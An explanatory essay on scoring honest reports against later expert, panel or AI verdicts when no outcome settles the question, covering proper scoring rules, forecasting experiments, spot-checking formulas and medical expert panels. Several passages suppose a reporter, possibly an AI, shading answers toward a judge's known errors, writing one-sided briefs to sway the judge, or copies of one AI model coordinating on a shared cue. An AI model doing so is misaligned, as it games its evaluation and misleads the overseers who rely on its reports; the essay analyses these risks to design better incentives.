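# Rewarding honest reports by later expert or AI judgment when no outcome settles the question

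## Scoring a report when no outcome will settle the question

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists used such rules first, and economists, forecasting tournaments and AI developers have since adopted them. The usual method needs a resolved outcome, which is a fact that shows whether the forecast came true. For many questions, that fact never becomes known, or becomes known too late to reward the forecaster. Nobody will observe what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected, and anyone who makes a forecast for the year 2200 will be dead by then.

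One substitute for the missing outcome is a later verdict, an approach called deferred evaluation. The reporter (the person or AI model making the statement) answers now, and a judge with more information, time or ability gives the verdict later. The judge may be a single expert, a panel, a crowd or a stronger AI model. The scoring formula still works with a verdict in place of the outcome, but it now rewards the reporter for predicting that verdict well. Whether the best prediction is also the honest answer depends on the mistakes the judge makes and how much the reporter knows about them.

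### A question with no answer key

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths across 185 countries and territories in their first year. They fitted an epidemic model to each country's officially reported COVID-19 deaths, ran it again without vaccines, and calculated the difference in deaths. When they fitted the model instead to excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring, the estimate rose to 19.8 million. A later study by John Ioannidis and colleagues gave a far lower estimate, even though it covered five years. The science news service Scimex, in *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, reports their range as 1.4 to 4.0 million.

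Suppose someone asks a forecaster for the probability that vaccination prevented more than 10 million deaths in that first year, and the forecaster says 0.7. Scoring that answer requires a 1 if the claim is true or a 0 if it is false. Death registers cannot supply either number, because they don't record who would have died without vaccines. To get an estimate, Watson and colleagues had to assume that the underlying spread of the virus would have followed the same course without vaccines, and they did not try to estimate how governments, the public or the virus itself would have behaved differently. Better data could narrow the gap between 19.8 million and 2.5 million, but any estimate would still depend on simulating a year that nobody observed.

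Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can check, and counts the causal effects of policy among the standard cases. Policy-makers rarely get evidence about the decision they did not take. Such questions can stay open for a long time. Sixteen years after the US Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, Gangopadhyaya, Schiman and Kaestner (2026) examined its effect on mortality in *Did the Affordable Care Act Save Lives?* Even a small chance of an eventual answer would be enough for the ordinary method to work, since, as Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule stays proper when it is multiplied by the probability of a check, but for the vaccine question that probability is zero.

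### The Brier score

The most widely used proper rule for yes-or-no questions goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write r for the report and Y for the outcome, with Y equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

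(r − Y)²

It is a penalty, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some authors subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.) Now let p be the probability that the reporter actually believes. The penalty the reporter expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reporter cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the question is. The other term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, which proves that the rule is proper. A reporter who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

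Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a 2026 teaching page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives the absolute difference between report and outcome as a counterexample and leaves the proof to the student. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting certainty in whichever outcome they think more likely.

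The Brier proof assumes that the reporter cares only about the expected score and that the report does not influence Y. The second assumption can go unstated for weather forecasts, because rain does not depend on the forecast, but a judge's verdict may well depend on the report.

### Putting a verdict in place of the outcome

Let J be the judge's verdict: 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. Let m be the verdict the reporter expects on average. As long as the report does not affect the verdict, the expected penalty becomes

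E[(r − J)²] = (r − m)² + Var(J)

where Var(J) measures how widely the verdict might scatter around m. By the same reasoning as before, the best report is m, the expected verdict. The reporter's own probability p has disappeared from the formula. It matters only through what it implies about the judge.

An honest report therefore gets the best expected score when m equals p. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove this for the Brier score in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They show that a score against a stand-in is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in's expected value equals the true probability. They wanted to score forecasts before the outcomes were known, but their result also holds when the outcomes are never known. Individual verdicts can be wrong as long as their errors average out.

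Judges who answer yes or no usually violate it. Take one who wrongly says no to 20% of true claims and wrongly says yes to 10% of false ones, and a reporter who believes the vaccine claim with probability 0.7. If the claim is true, the judge says yes with probability 0.8; if it is false, with probability 0.1. The expected verdict is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59

so the reporter does best to say 0.59. The temptation is mild. An honest 0.7 costs an extra 0.11², or about 0.012, on top of roughly 0.24 that the reporter cannot avoid, and many people would not bother to shade their answer for that. The extra cost grows with the square of the gap, though, so a judge who is three times as far off creates nine times the incentive.

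For this judge, the best report is always 0.1 + 0.7p. A reporter who is certain that a claim is true should say 0.8, and one who is certain that it is false should say 0.1. The best report equals the reporter's belief only when that belief is one third. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can recover p from the report, and *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) builds that correction into the score itself. The paper also proves that the correction fails when the two error rates add up to exactly 1, because the verdict is then statistically independent of the truth. For example, a judge who says no to 60% of true claims and yes to 40% of false ones says yes 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The best report to such a judge is 0.4 on every question, so no formula can recover the reporter's belief from it.

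### When the judge ends up knowing more

Much of the appeal of deferred evaluation rests on the favourable case in which the reporter's best guess at the later verdict is the reporter's present belief. This holds if the judge will eventually know everything relevant that the reporter knows now, and perhaps much more (a condition called nested information), and if the judge also reasons well from that evidence, starts from the same background assumptions as the reporter, and gives the resulting probability as the verdict.

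Honest reporting minimises the expected penalty because nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Say the reporter believes 0.7 and knows that a large new mortality study is coming. A well-informed person will believe 0.9 if the study goes one way and 0.5 if it goes the other. If the two results are equally likely, the average is 0.7. If the average were 0.8, the reporter would already have grounds to believe 0.8. When the penalty is the squared distance between the report and the later judgment, saying 0.7 carries an expected penalty of 0.04, because the judgment will be 0.2 away either way. Saying 0.9 in the hope of a favourable study doubles the expected penalty to 0.08.

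The form of the verdict matters even here. If the same judge must answer yes or no, and says yes only when the probability is above one half, the study leads to a yes in the first case and a no in the second. The expected verdict is then 0.5, so the reporter should say 0.5, even though the judge has made no reasoning error. Asking the judge for a probability avoids this problem.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) includes a lemma showing that, among people who start from the same assumptions, the one with more information expects the better proper score. That is a good reason to pick well-informed judges, but nested information requires the judge to know everything relevant that the reporter knows, which is stricter than knowing more overall. A professor with forty years in the field can fail this requirement if the reporter has relevant data in an unpublished spreadsheet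 that the professor hasn't seen.

Suppose a reporter has seen such a spreadsheet, believes the claim with probability 0.95, and is sure that the judge will never see it. If the judge will arrive at 0.6 from the public evidence, the reporter's best report is 0.6, which leaves out the private information that made the reporter worth asking. An honest report would lose an extra 0.35², about 0.12, ten times the loss in the earlier example. Lehmann describes an everyday version from a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, does better to write "lynx".

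Reporters can solve the problem by giving the judge their evidence, if the judge can check and understand it. This is often feasible, and when it is, letting reporters attach evidence helps more than any refinement of the score. Sharing evidence doesn't work when the knowledge is tacit or confidential, or when the reporter understands more than the judge can follow, as an AI system might.

### Mistakes the reporter can use

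The judge's average accuracy says little about how honest the reports will be. What counts is how the mistakes look from the reporter's side.

A random error is one that the reporter can neither foresee in the particular case nor affect. For example, a panel member might tick the wrong box on one question in fifty, and nobody can tell in advance which one. If verdicts are probabilities and the errors scatter evenly around the right value, the best report stays the same, but scores become noisier and it takes more questions to tell a good reporter from a poor one. If verdicts are yes or no, random errors shift the best report away from p, as with the judge who made 0.59 the best answer. The same formula gives the shift on every question, so someone who knows the error rates can correct for it.

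A predictable error is one that the reporter can foresee from the question. For example, Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines averted about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries using official COVID-19 deaths, and about 180,000 using excess deaths. The estimates differ because many of those countries record only a fraction of deaths. If a judge always relies on official counts, the judge will say no when asked whether vaccines prevented more than 100,000 deaths in those countries. A reporter who is 90% sure that they did will receive a penalty of 0.81 for an honest report of 0.9, but no penalty for a report of 0. The same reporter might have no reason to misreport on a question about rich countries, where death registration is good. An average error rate for this judge would hide the difference, and a correction based on that average would be wrong for both groups of countries.

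An inducible error is one that the reporter can cause by what it says. Suppose the judge reads the reporter's argument before deciding. If the reporter gives a balanced account and reports 0.7, the judge says yes with probability 0.7, and the expected penalty is 0.21. If the reporter writes a one-sided brief and reports 1, the judge says yes with probability 0.9, and the expected penalty falls to 0.10. The proof that the best report is the expected verdict no longer applies, because m now depends on what the reporter says. The reporter can lower its penalty by influencing the verdict instead of only predicting it, and a more persuasive reporter gains more by doing so.

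Witkowski and colleagues observe that forecasters can exploit a bias in the stand-in only if they know what it is, which they think is perhaps unlikely. That is fair for a volunteer who answers a few questions and never meets the same judge again, but less reassuring when one judge scores the same reporter repeatedly, because the reporter can learn the bias from the scores. Lehmann recounts a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues paid online workers according to how their reports compared with other workers' reports. Over repeated rounds, the workers quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The game was so simple that the profitable lie was easy to find. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the flat fee looked better than it would on a hard question, where it gives nobody a reason to do the work. Still, the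 experiment undercuts the assumption that people will fail to notice when they can gain from a false report.

### Ways of resolving a forecast

Forecasting platforms met a milder form of this problem early on, because even questions about observable events can be ambiguous. David Manheim, who has written about how these platforms settle questions, lists their options. The strictest is to commit in advance to one source and one number. A platform can also write longer rules that cover what happens if the source closes down or starts to publish a range. It can declare the question ambiguous and score nobody, or let traders bet on whether the question will be declared ambiguous. It can also resolve the question to a probability. For example, if rain stops a baseball game in the seventh inning, the question might resolve to the share of past games won by teams in the same position.

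The remaining options on Manheim's list bring in a judge. Organisers can keep their written criteria and call on outsiders only for disputed cases. The organisers of one contest promised to consult at least three independent people who did not know who had made which forecast. Organisers can also ask forecasters from the start to predict what a group of experts will decide. Or they can ask for a forecast of a future forecast. For example, people could predict what a market in 2030 will forecast for the price of gold in 2100, and the traders of 2030 may in turn be predicting the forecast of a market in 2040.

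The chain of forecasts about the gold price ends in a fact. If each group of forecasters knows everything the previous group knew and reasons well, the earliest forecasters should report their honest expectation of the price, however long the chain is. A chain of forecasts about vaccine deaths never reaches such a fact, so somebody has to end it with a verdict, and errors in that verdict affect every earlier forecast. If the final judge is the one who misses 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, a first forecaster who believes 0.7 should still report 0.59, whether the chain has one link or ten.

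A question with strict resolution criteria can still reward good forecasts of the wrong thing, even when it has a resolved outcome and a proper score. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim gives the example of a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020, where forecasters end up predicting how fast governments roll out tests. Manheim would let the question's intent decide when the wording is ambiguous, but not override clear wording. Forecasters mostly want questions resolved as written, while the people who read the forecasts want them resolved as intended, so there is a case for using a judge even where a number exists. However, forecasters must then spend some of their effort guessing how the judge will read the question.

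### A true report and a sincere one

A verdict on the vaccine claim is evidence about vaccines, but it doesn't directly show whether the reporter was honest, since someone can sincerely believe a falsehood or accidentally state a truth while trying to lie. People who talk about "rewarding honesty" usually don't separate accuracy from honesty, because under a proper score with a real outcome one payment rewards both. Shalizi's exercises treat them separately. In the first, which concerns accuracy, a forecaster with the right probability beats one with the wrong probability over a long run of events, so the result depends on the world. The second concerns honesty. A forecaster expects to lose by announcing something other than their belief, and this result depends only on the forecaster's own expectations.

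*AlphaBet* (2026), which uses proper scores to train AI systems that forecast events, makes a related distinction between two ways a forecast can fall short. An information gap is the difference between the probability that the full record available at the time would support and the probability supported by the material the system gathered. A reporting gap is the difference between the probability supported by that material and the one the system states. Closing either gap improves the expected score when forecasts are scored against real outcomes, but when a verdict replaces the outcome, opening a reporting gap can improve it. The reporter who believes 0.7 and says 0.59 expects a better score because of that 0.11 gap.

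Suppose two reporters are scored against the judge who will say 0.6. One believes 0.6 and reports it. The other has seen the spreadsheet and believes 0.95, but also reports 0.6. Both get a perfect score. Telling them apart would require evidence about what each of them believed, and a judge of vaccine deaths has no reason to collect it.

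## One trusted evaluator and a random sample of claims

The simplest substitute for a missing outcome is the verdict of one careful person whom everyone trusts, but that person rarely has time to judge every question. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who was building an online forecasting tool, proposed a method called prediction-augmented evaluation to get around this. Many people, or AI models, predict what the evaluator would conclude about each item on a long list. The evaluator then examines a few items chosen at random, and the predictors are scored against those verdicts. For the remaining items, the combined prediction serves as the verdict.

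In Gooen's example, a reviewer called Samantha rates research papers from 1 to 10. Predictors have a month to state probabilities for her ratings of 100 papers, and then she rates ten of them, drawn at random. If a review normally takes her four hours, she can spend forty on each of the ten in the time that all 100 would have taken. Predictors don't know which ten will be drawn, so they have a reason to predict carefully for every paper. After several rounds, their record on the rated papers shows how far to trust their predictions about the others.

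Gooen also considered letting the evaluator, Samantha, challenge whichever predictions look most doubtful. That would use her time better, but predictors might then neglect the papers they expect her to skip. Some predictors would also learn which arguments she likes and write summaries to persuade her. The summaries could save her time, but they could also lead her into errors, because a predictor gains whenever her judgment moves towards the forecast.

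*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation staff member, describes a version for AI predictors. A teacher grades 100 of 1,000 assignments, several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that comes closest to the teacher's 100 grades supplies the rest. If only the closest model is rewarded, a builder can enter many models that guess differently and win with whichever gets lucky. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta give this as one reason to have predictors stake money on their answers instead. Their scheme distributes grants among the software projects that the Ethereum blockchain relies on, according to what traders expect a jury to say each is worth.

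### A verdict due in ten years

Gooen later applied the idea to a question that no outcome would settle. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, a group predicts what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP between 2020 and 2030.

Gooen argues that this judge need not know more than the predictors. Suppose the predictors are well calibrated, so that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and they put their evidence in comments the judge can read. Further research by the judge would then make the predictors' scores more variable without changing their best prediction. The judge would mainly need to gather roughly what the predictors knew and check that they were calibrated.

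This is an easy way to get nested information, because the judge receives the predictors' evidence. It depends on the predictors sharing that evidence, including the parts that count against their own forecasts. Gooen expects them to share much of it because it will generally support their side, but that also gives them a reason to leave out evidence that doesn't. A judge who reads only what the predictors wrote will also have trouble spotting a mistake they all made.

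### Ten claims from a history book

Jacob Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues tried the method in 2019 and discussed the results in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Their evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for blog posts that test a book's reliability by checking some of its claims. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe since 1750. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim writing down a first estimate, or prior. Each prior was a distribution over where she thought her belief might settle after ten more hours of research.

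Forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim, and explained their reasoning in comments. The team recruited the main group of 19 forecasters through forecasting platforms and events linked to the effective altruism movement. Each received a fixed sum plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. The bonus gave forecasters a reason to withhold good evidence, since a helpful comment would improve the forecast they had to beat, but several wrote detailed comments anyway.

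Van Nostrand spent six hours in total researching eight claims chosen at random from the ten. She could read the forecasters' sources and models, but the team had removed their probabilities and opinions. After she settled on her verdicts, she saw the full comments and predictions and could revise her verdicts, but she didn't change any.

The team used a version of the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is a perfect score on a yes-or-no question, and lower is worse. The average forecast of the 19 scored about −0.5, roughly the score for putting 70% on the right answer to such a question. Van Nostrand's own priors scored about −4, roughly the score for putting 5% on it.

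After the main experiment, the team repeated it with slight changes, using crowdworkers from an online platform, who also scored about −4. The comparison favors the first group, because the crowdworkers put in less effort and did not know that Van Nostrand would give the verdicts.

The team estimated that a combined forecast from the 19 forecasters took 120% of the resources needed to ask Van Nostrand directly, leaving out the organisers' time. Per unit of resources, the forecasters produced a little over 70% as much improvement as she did. The method is supposed to be worthwhile when the list is much longer than the evaluator can handle. This experiment could not test that, because she judged eight claims out of ten.

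### What the experiment tested

The team suspected that the forecasters had mostly helped by adding uncertainty to Van Nostrand's priors, and that averaging two or three forecasts achieved most of the effect. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes a narrow estimate that misses, so widening her priors might have produced part of the improvement from −4 to −0.5 without any research.

Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' comments and based her verdicts partly on sources they had found. A forecaster who relied on a misleading source could therefore have passed the error on to her and then received credit for predicting her mistaken verdict. The team acknowledged this risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy and suggested repeating the exercise on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments.

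The team also tested Van Nostrand's consistency. She drew two of the eight claims at random and researched each for another three hours. She waited a week before rereading her notes on the other six and judging them again. The team found her highly consistent, which is evidence that she turned research into numbers in a stable way. It doesn't show that the numbers were right, because someone who misunderstands eighteenth-century French wages will probably still misunderstand them a week later. The value estimates didn't test her accuracy either, because the team treated the average of each of her final distributions as the true answer.

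In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that forecasters from Van Nostrand's social circle might share her biases and so predict her mistakes without trying. Another noted that a forecaster who thinks the evaluator is biased earns nothing for telling her. The team had proposed asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions, and giving more weight to people who predict her accurately but disagree with her. That could produce useful leads, but the forecasters' own beliefs would not be scored.

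Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, so that traders can't adjust their prices for the jurors' biases. This should work for one juror's quirks, but traders can still adjust for a bias that nearly everyone eligible for the jury shares.

Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues call their work an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. They added the crowdworkers as an afterthought and doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original scheme had proved too harsh. In two earlier pilots, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted the evaluations poorly. The third attempt supports the modest claim that a small group can sometimes predict a careful researcher's conclusions.

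A 2026 trial with real money had less success. In Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), the judge was Clément Lesaege, the chief technology officer of Kleros and a co-author of *Deep Funding*. He rated films on a scale of 0 to 100, and 113 people traded on the ratings he would give to 16 of them. He watched five, and the market's predictions for those were off by 32 points on average. ChatGPT's predictions were off by 42 points when it had only public information, but by 19 when it had his rating history. Knowing a judge's past ratings is harmless when the question is about his taste, but on a factual question it would help a predictor match his errors.

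Only one of the five films was drawn at random. Lesaege chose another, and the other three had the highest market prices. The highest prices tend to be overestimates, and the market was 37 to 47 points too high on those three, compared with 17 on the random one. Kleros blames other biases, including Lesaege's tendency to remember and rate films he liked. Five films are too few to separate the causes, but a random sample would have removed the bias from selecting high prices.

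### How often to check

Trusted judgments are hard to collect, even with good software. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes collecting jurors' judgments for Deep Funding, reports that about 20 people completed the full process in roughly three months, mostly after personal requests. Anyone running such a scheme will therefore want to know how few checks are enough.

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report earns the best expected score even if the chance of a check is small, but this assumes the reporter already has an answer. Finding an answer takes work, so if checks are rare enough, a reporter does better to guess.

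Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out the minimum amount of checking needed. Their main example is a course in which students grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay properly or just glance at its length and formatting. With some probability, a teaching assistant grades the same essay, and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward whether or not they read the essay properly, so only the chance of a check gives them a reason to do so.

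Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give a simple formula for the case of two possible answers. Let c be the cost of doing the work and R the reward for agreeing with the trusted evaluator. Let h be the chance that a careful answer agrees and g the chance that the best effortless guess agrees. Work pays if the probability of a check, p, satisfies

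p × R × (h − g) ≥ c

Suppose half the claims on a list are true, and the reporter (after doing the work) and the evaluator each get 90% of claims right, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so h is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A guess agrees half the time, so g is 0.5. If the work is worth $2 of the reporter's time and agreement pays $25, the minimum is

p = 2 / (25 × 0.32) = 0.25

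The evaluator must check one claim in four. Checking fewer is possible if the reward rises in proportion:

| Share of claims checked | Reward needed for agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | $6.25 |
| 25% | $25 |
| 10% | $62.50 |
| 1% | $625 |

If unchecked claims pay nothing, a careful reporter earns about $5.13 per claim on average in every row. Checking fewer claims therefore saves the evaluator's time but doesn't reduce the average prize money, and it makes the reporter's pay depend more on luck. At a 1% rate, someone who works carefully through 100 claims has a 44% chance of earning nothing. The formula assumes that people care only about average pay, but many would want more than $625 to accept those odds. Severe fines for failing a check would also allow fewer checks, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most real schemes can't make people pay.

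Gao and colleagues assume that the trusted evaluations are noisy but unbiased. If the evaluator's errors are predictable, more claims have to be checked. Suppose a reporter can guess the evaluator's verdict from the wording of a claim 75% of the time, while careful work still agrees with it 82% of the time. The advantage of working falls from 0.32 to 0.07, and the formula gives a minimum p of 1.14, so at $25 even checking every claim would not make the work worthwhile.

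Zarkoob and colleagues show that an organiser can use fewer trusted grades if the chance of a check depends on what the student reported. If a problem set is known to be very hard, for example, a run of high marks might deserve extra scrutiny. Gooen's worry about selective evaluation still applies, because reporters can respond to the pattern of checks. Zarkoob and colleagues therefore choose the probabilities so that honest work remains each student's best option whatever the others do. Their best scheme sometimes ignores an available grade from a teaching assistant, because using it on every student would weaken the incentives and require more checks overall.

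### Adding rewards for agreement with peers

Peer prediction rewards a report according to how it compares with other people's reports. Gao and colleagues proved that, for a large set of peer-prediction schemes, using one to reward reports on unchecked claims requires the evaluator to make at least as many checks as the flat payment does.

Reporters can agree with each other without doing the work. If every student grades by length, their grades match perfectly, and a student who switches to reading the essays will often disagree with the others and lose payments for agreement. A payment formula that uses only the grades can't distinguish grades based on quality from grades based on length. The checks then have to make up for those lost payments as well as the effort of reading.

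In the example above, replace the flat payment with $4 for matching another reporter on any unchecked claim. Suppose that all the others answer according to some shared cue that has nothing to do with the truth, such as whether the claim has an even number of words. Following the cue earns the $4 every time, and careful work earns it half the time. Working now pays if

p × 25 × 0.32 ≥ 2 + (1 − p) × 4 × 0.5

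which gives a minimum p of 0.4 instead of 0.25. Gao and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, which is to make universal honesty pay everyone better than universal use of the cue, even if nobody would abandon the cue alone. That takes a check rate of about 31% here, still more than the flat payment needs.

Xu and colleagues dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a scheme by the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate people as well as the scheme does, and they cite earlier results in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of tasks. Those results apply when people already work fairly hard. Xu and colleagues also assume that reporters truthfully state whatever they observe, so reporters cannot coordinate on a cue.

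Their assumption may be reasonable for reporters who work separately on varied tasks and have little chance to learn what the others do. It is harder to defend for a stable group that answers similar questions for months, or for many copies of one AI model, which could pick the same cue without communicating. The flat payment is safer for these groups because each reporter's reward depends only on the evaluator.

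## Expert panels as the answer key in forecasting and medicine

A forecaster who predicts one evaluator's verdicts can exploit that person's quirks, but a panel reduces the influence of any one member. In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, who worked on the history-book experiment, and his colleague Ben Goldhaber proposed a standing panel for forecasts about AI, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Any forecasting project could submit questions too vague for fixed criteria, and volunteer AI researchers would settle them.

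In their main example, a forecaster in 2000 has to predict whether, by 2020, a program will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The technique behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would very plausibly have worked, but nobody had bothered to apply it to Othello. Under strict criteria the answer is therefore no, and a good forecaster would have spent time guessing which projects would interest researchers. The Council could instead rule on whether someone with 2020 technology would have succeeded.

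Members of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council could also compare results across two tests when the field replaces one with the other, or decide what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge" in a program that is supposed to learn from scratch. They could also judge how plausible a research agenda looks three years later. The council's request form includes a comparison of language-processing tests as a sample request.

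The plan called for at least five members from different organisations and specialties. They would meet about once a quarter and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. The organisers would prepare background reading and expected members to need about two hours to decide a whole batch of questions, whereas Van Nostrand took about 45 minutes on a single claim.

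Forecasters would be predicting the panel's vote, so the question's wording matters. The full Othello question asked whether success would seem more than 95% certain. Members who thought success 90% likely should vote no, and a forecaster who expected those votes should give a probability near 0. Someone reading that forecast could easily conclude that a superhuman program was very unlikely.

Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted evaluators whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the underlying facts. That is difficult when a council's membership is public, because forecasters can read what the members have written. The organisers also planned to publish past verdicts as a guide to later ones. This should make a council more consistent, but it also lets forecasters see where the council tends to go wrong.

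*Long list of AI questions*, a later collection, writes many of its questions for a "resolution council" to judge, and notes that this helps only if some council is willing to judge them. Medical researchers have done this kind of judging for decades, so the best evidence about panels comes from them.

### How a panel diagnosis works

To measure a new test's accuracy, researchers need to know which patients have the disease. For dementia, heart failure and many other conditions, no single test shows this reliably. A panel of experts therefore reviews each patient's records and decides on a diagnosis, which the researchers treat as the right answer.

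In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels to establish the correct diagnosis. Most panels had two or three members, who usually worked from written summaries. About 80% of the panels saw the patient's history or the results of a physical examination, and 54% saw scans or other images.

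In 27% of the studies, the panel also learned what happened to the patient later, which makes the diagnosis a deferred evaluation. *Symptom checkers*, a review of apps that suggest diagnoses, calls this a "delayed-type reference standard". For example, in *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a committee of a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist judged why patients had fainted, with a year of follow-up to draw on. But waiting leaves the panel with better evidence about some patients than others, because some drop out and doctors order further tests for only some of the rest.

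Panels also differ in how they reach a decision. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, sorted 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022:

| How the panel decides | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Members judge separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Members discuss every case | 27% |
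| Members judge separately, then discuss the cases on which they disagree | 11% |
| Members judge separately, and another expert settles disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

Some researchers exclude patients the panel disagrees on. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because it removes the hardest cases and makes the test look more accurate than it is. Only 5% of the studies asked panel members how certain they were.

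The choice of procedure can change the answer substantially. Bertens, van Mourik and colleagues (2015), in *Staged decision making was an attractive alternative to a plenary approach*, compared three procedures in one study. The panel diagnosed heart failure in 46% of patients when the experts discussed every patient, 43% when they discussed only the disagreements, and 28% when a fixed rule combined their separate diagnoses. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, all three figures fell between 28% and 31%.

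Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether this panel will diagnose heart failure in a randomly chosen patient. With the same patients and records, the best answer is 0.46 under one procedure and 0.28 under another, and nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

### Would the panel say the same thing again?

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Expert panel diagnosis demonstrated high reproducibility as reference standard in infectious diseases* (2019) describes paediatricians who decided whether feverish children had a bacterial or a viral infection. When panels of three judged the same cases again, kappa between their old and new majority verdicts was 0.88 after six weeks and 0.80 after three years. For individual doctors, it was 0.77 and 0.65.

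A different panel may well reach a different diagnosis. *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion* reports a 2015 experiment in which Walsh and colleagues gave the same 70 patients to seven panels, each with at least one clinician, one radiologist and one pathologist. Agreement between panels, measured by kappa, was only 0.50 overall. It was 0.71 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, but 0.29 for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an inflammation set off by inhaled particles. A forecaster predicting a diagnosis of hypersensitivity pneumonitis would gain a good deal from knowing which panel will judge the case.

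Such checks are fairly rare. Only 17 of the 81 studies in the 2013 review gave figures for agreement. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) listed 20 items that researchers should report about a panel. They found that 30 published studies left out a third of these items on average.

High agreement can also mean that the cases were easy. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three specialists agreed completely on 97.5% of cases, but 91% of the images they agreed on showed no lesion. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters with different levels of training all agreed on 47% of images, and a two-to-one vote settled nearly all the rest.

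Discussion can raise agreement among experts without making them more confident. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes three experts who judged eleven patients with suspected brain disease. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94% after they met, while their average confidence stayed at about 85%. Agreement could have risen because the experts corrected each other's mistakes or because some gave way to be agreeable, and the agreement figures don't distinguish between the two.

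### Voting and discussion as labels for an eye-disease system

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two procedures as sources of labels for a medical AI system. Their system, built at Google, examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It grades the disease on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative.

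Three retina specialists graded the test images separately, then discussed each image they disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade. The researchers could then compare the majority of the original grades with the final grade for each of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade.

Discussion changed 113 grades, raising 97 and lowering 16. The final grades put 210 images at moderate or worse. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%) and had graded 22 of them as free of disease. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

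To find out why doctors disagree, Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the images. A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 images on which their majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion. In 16%, the doctors disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

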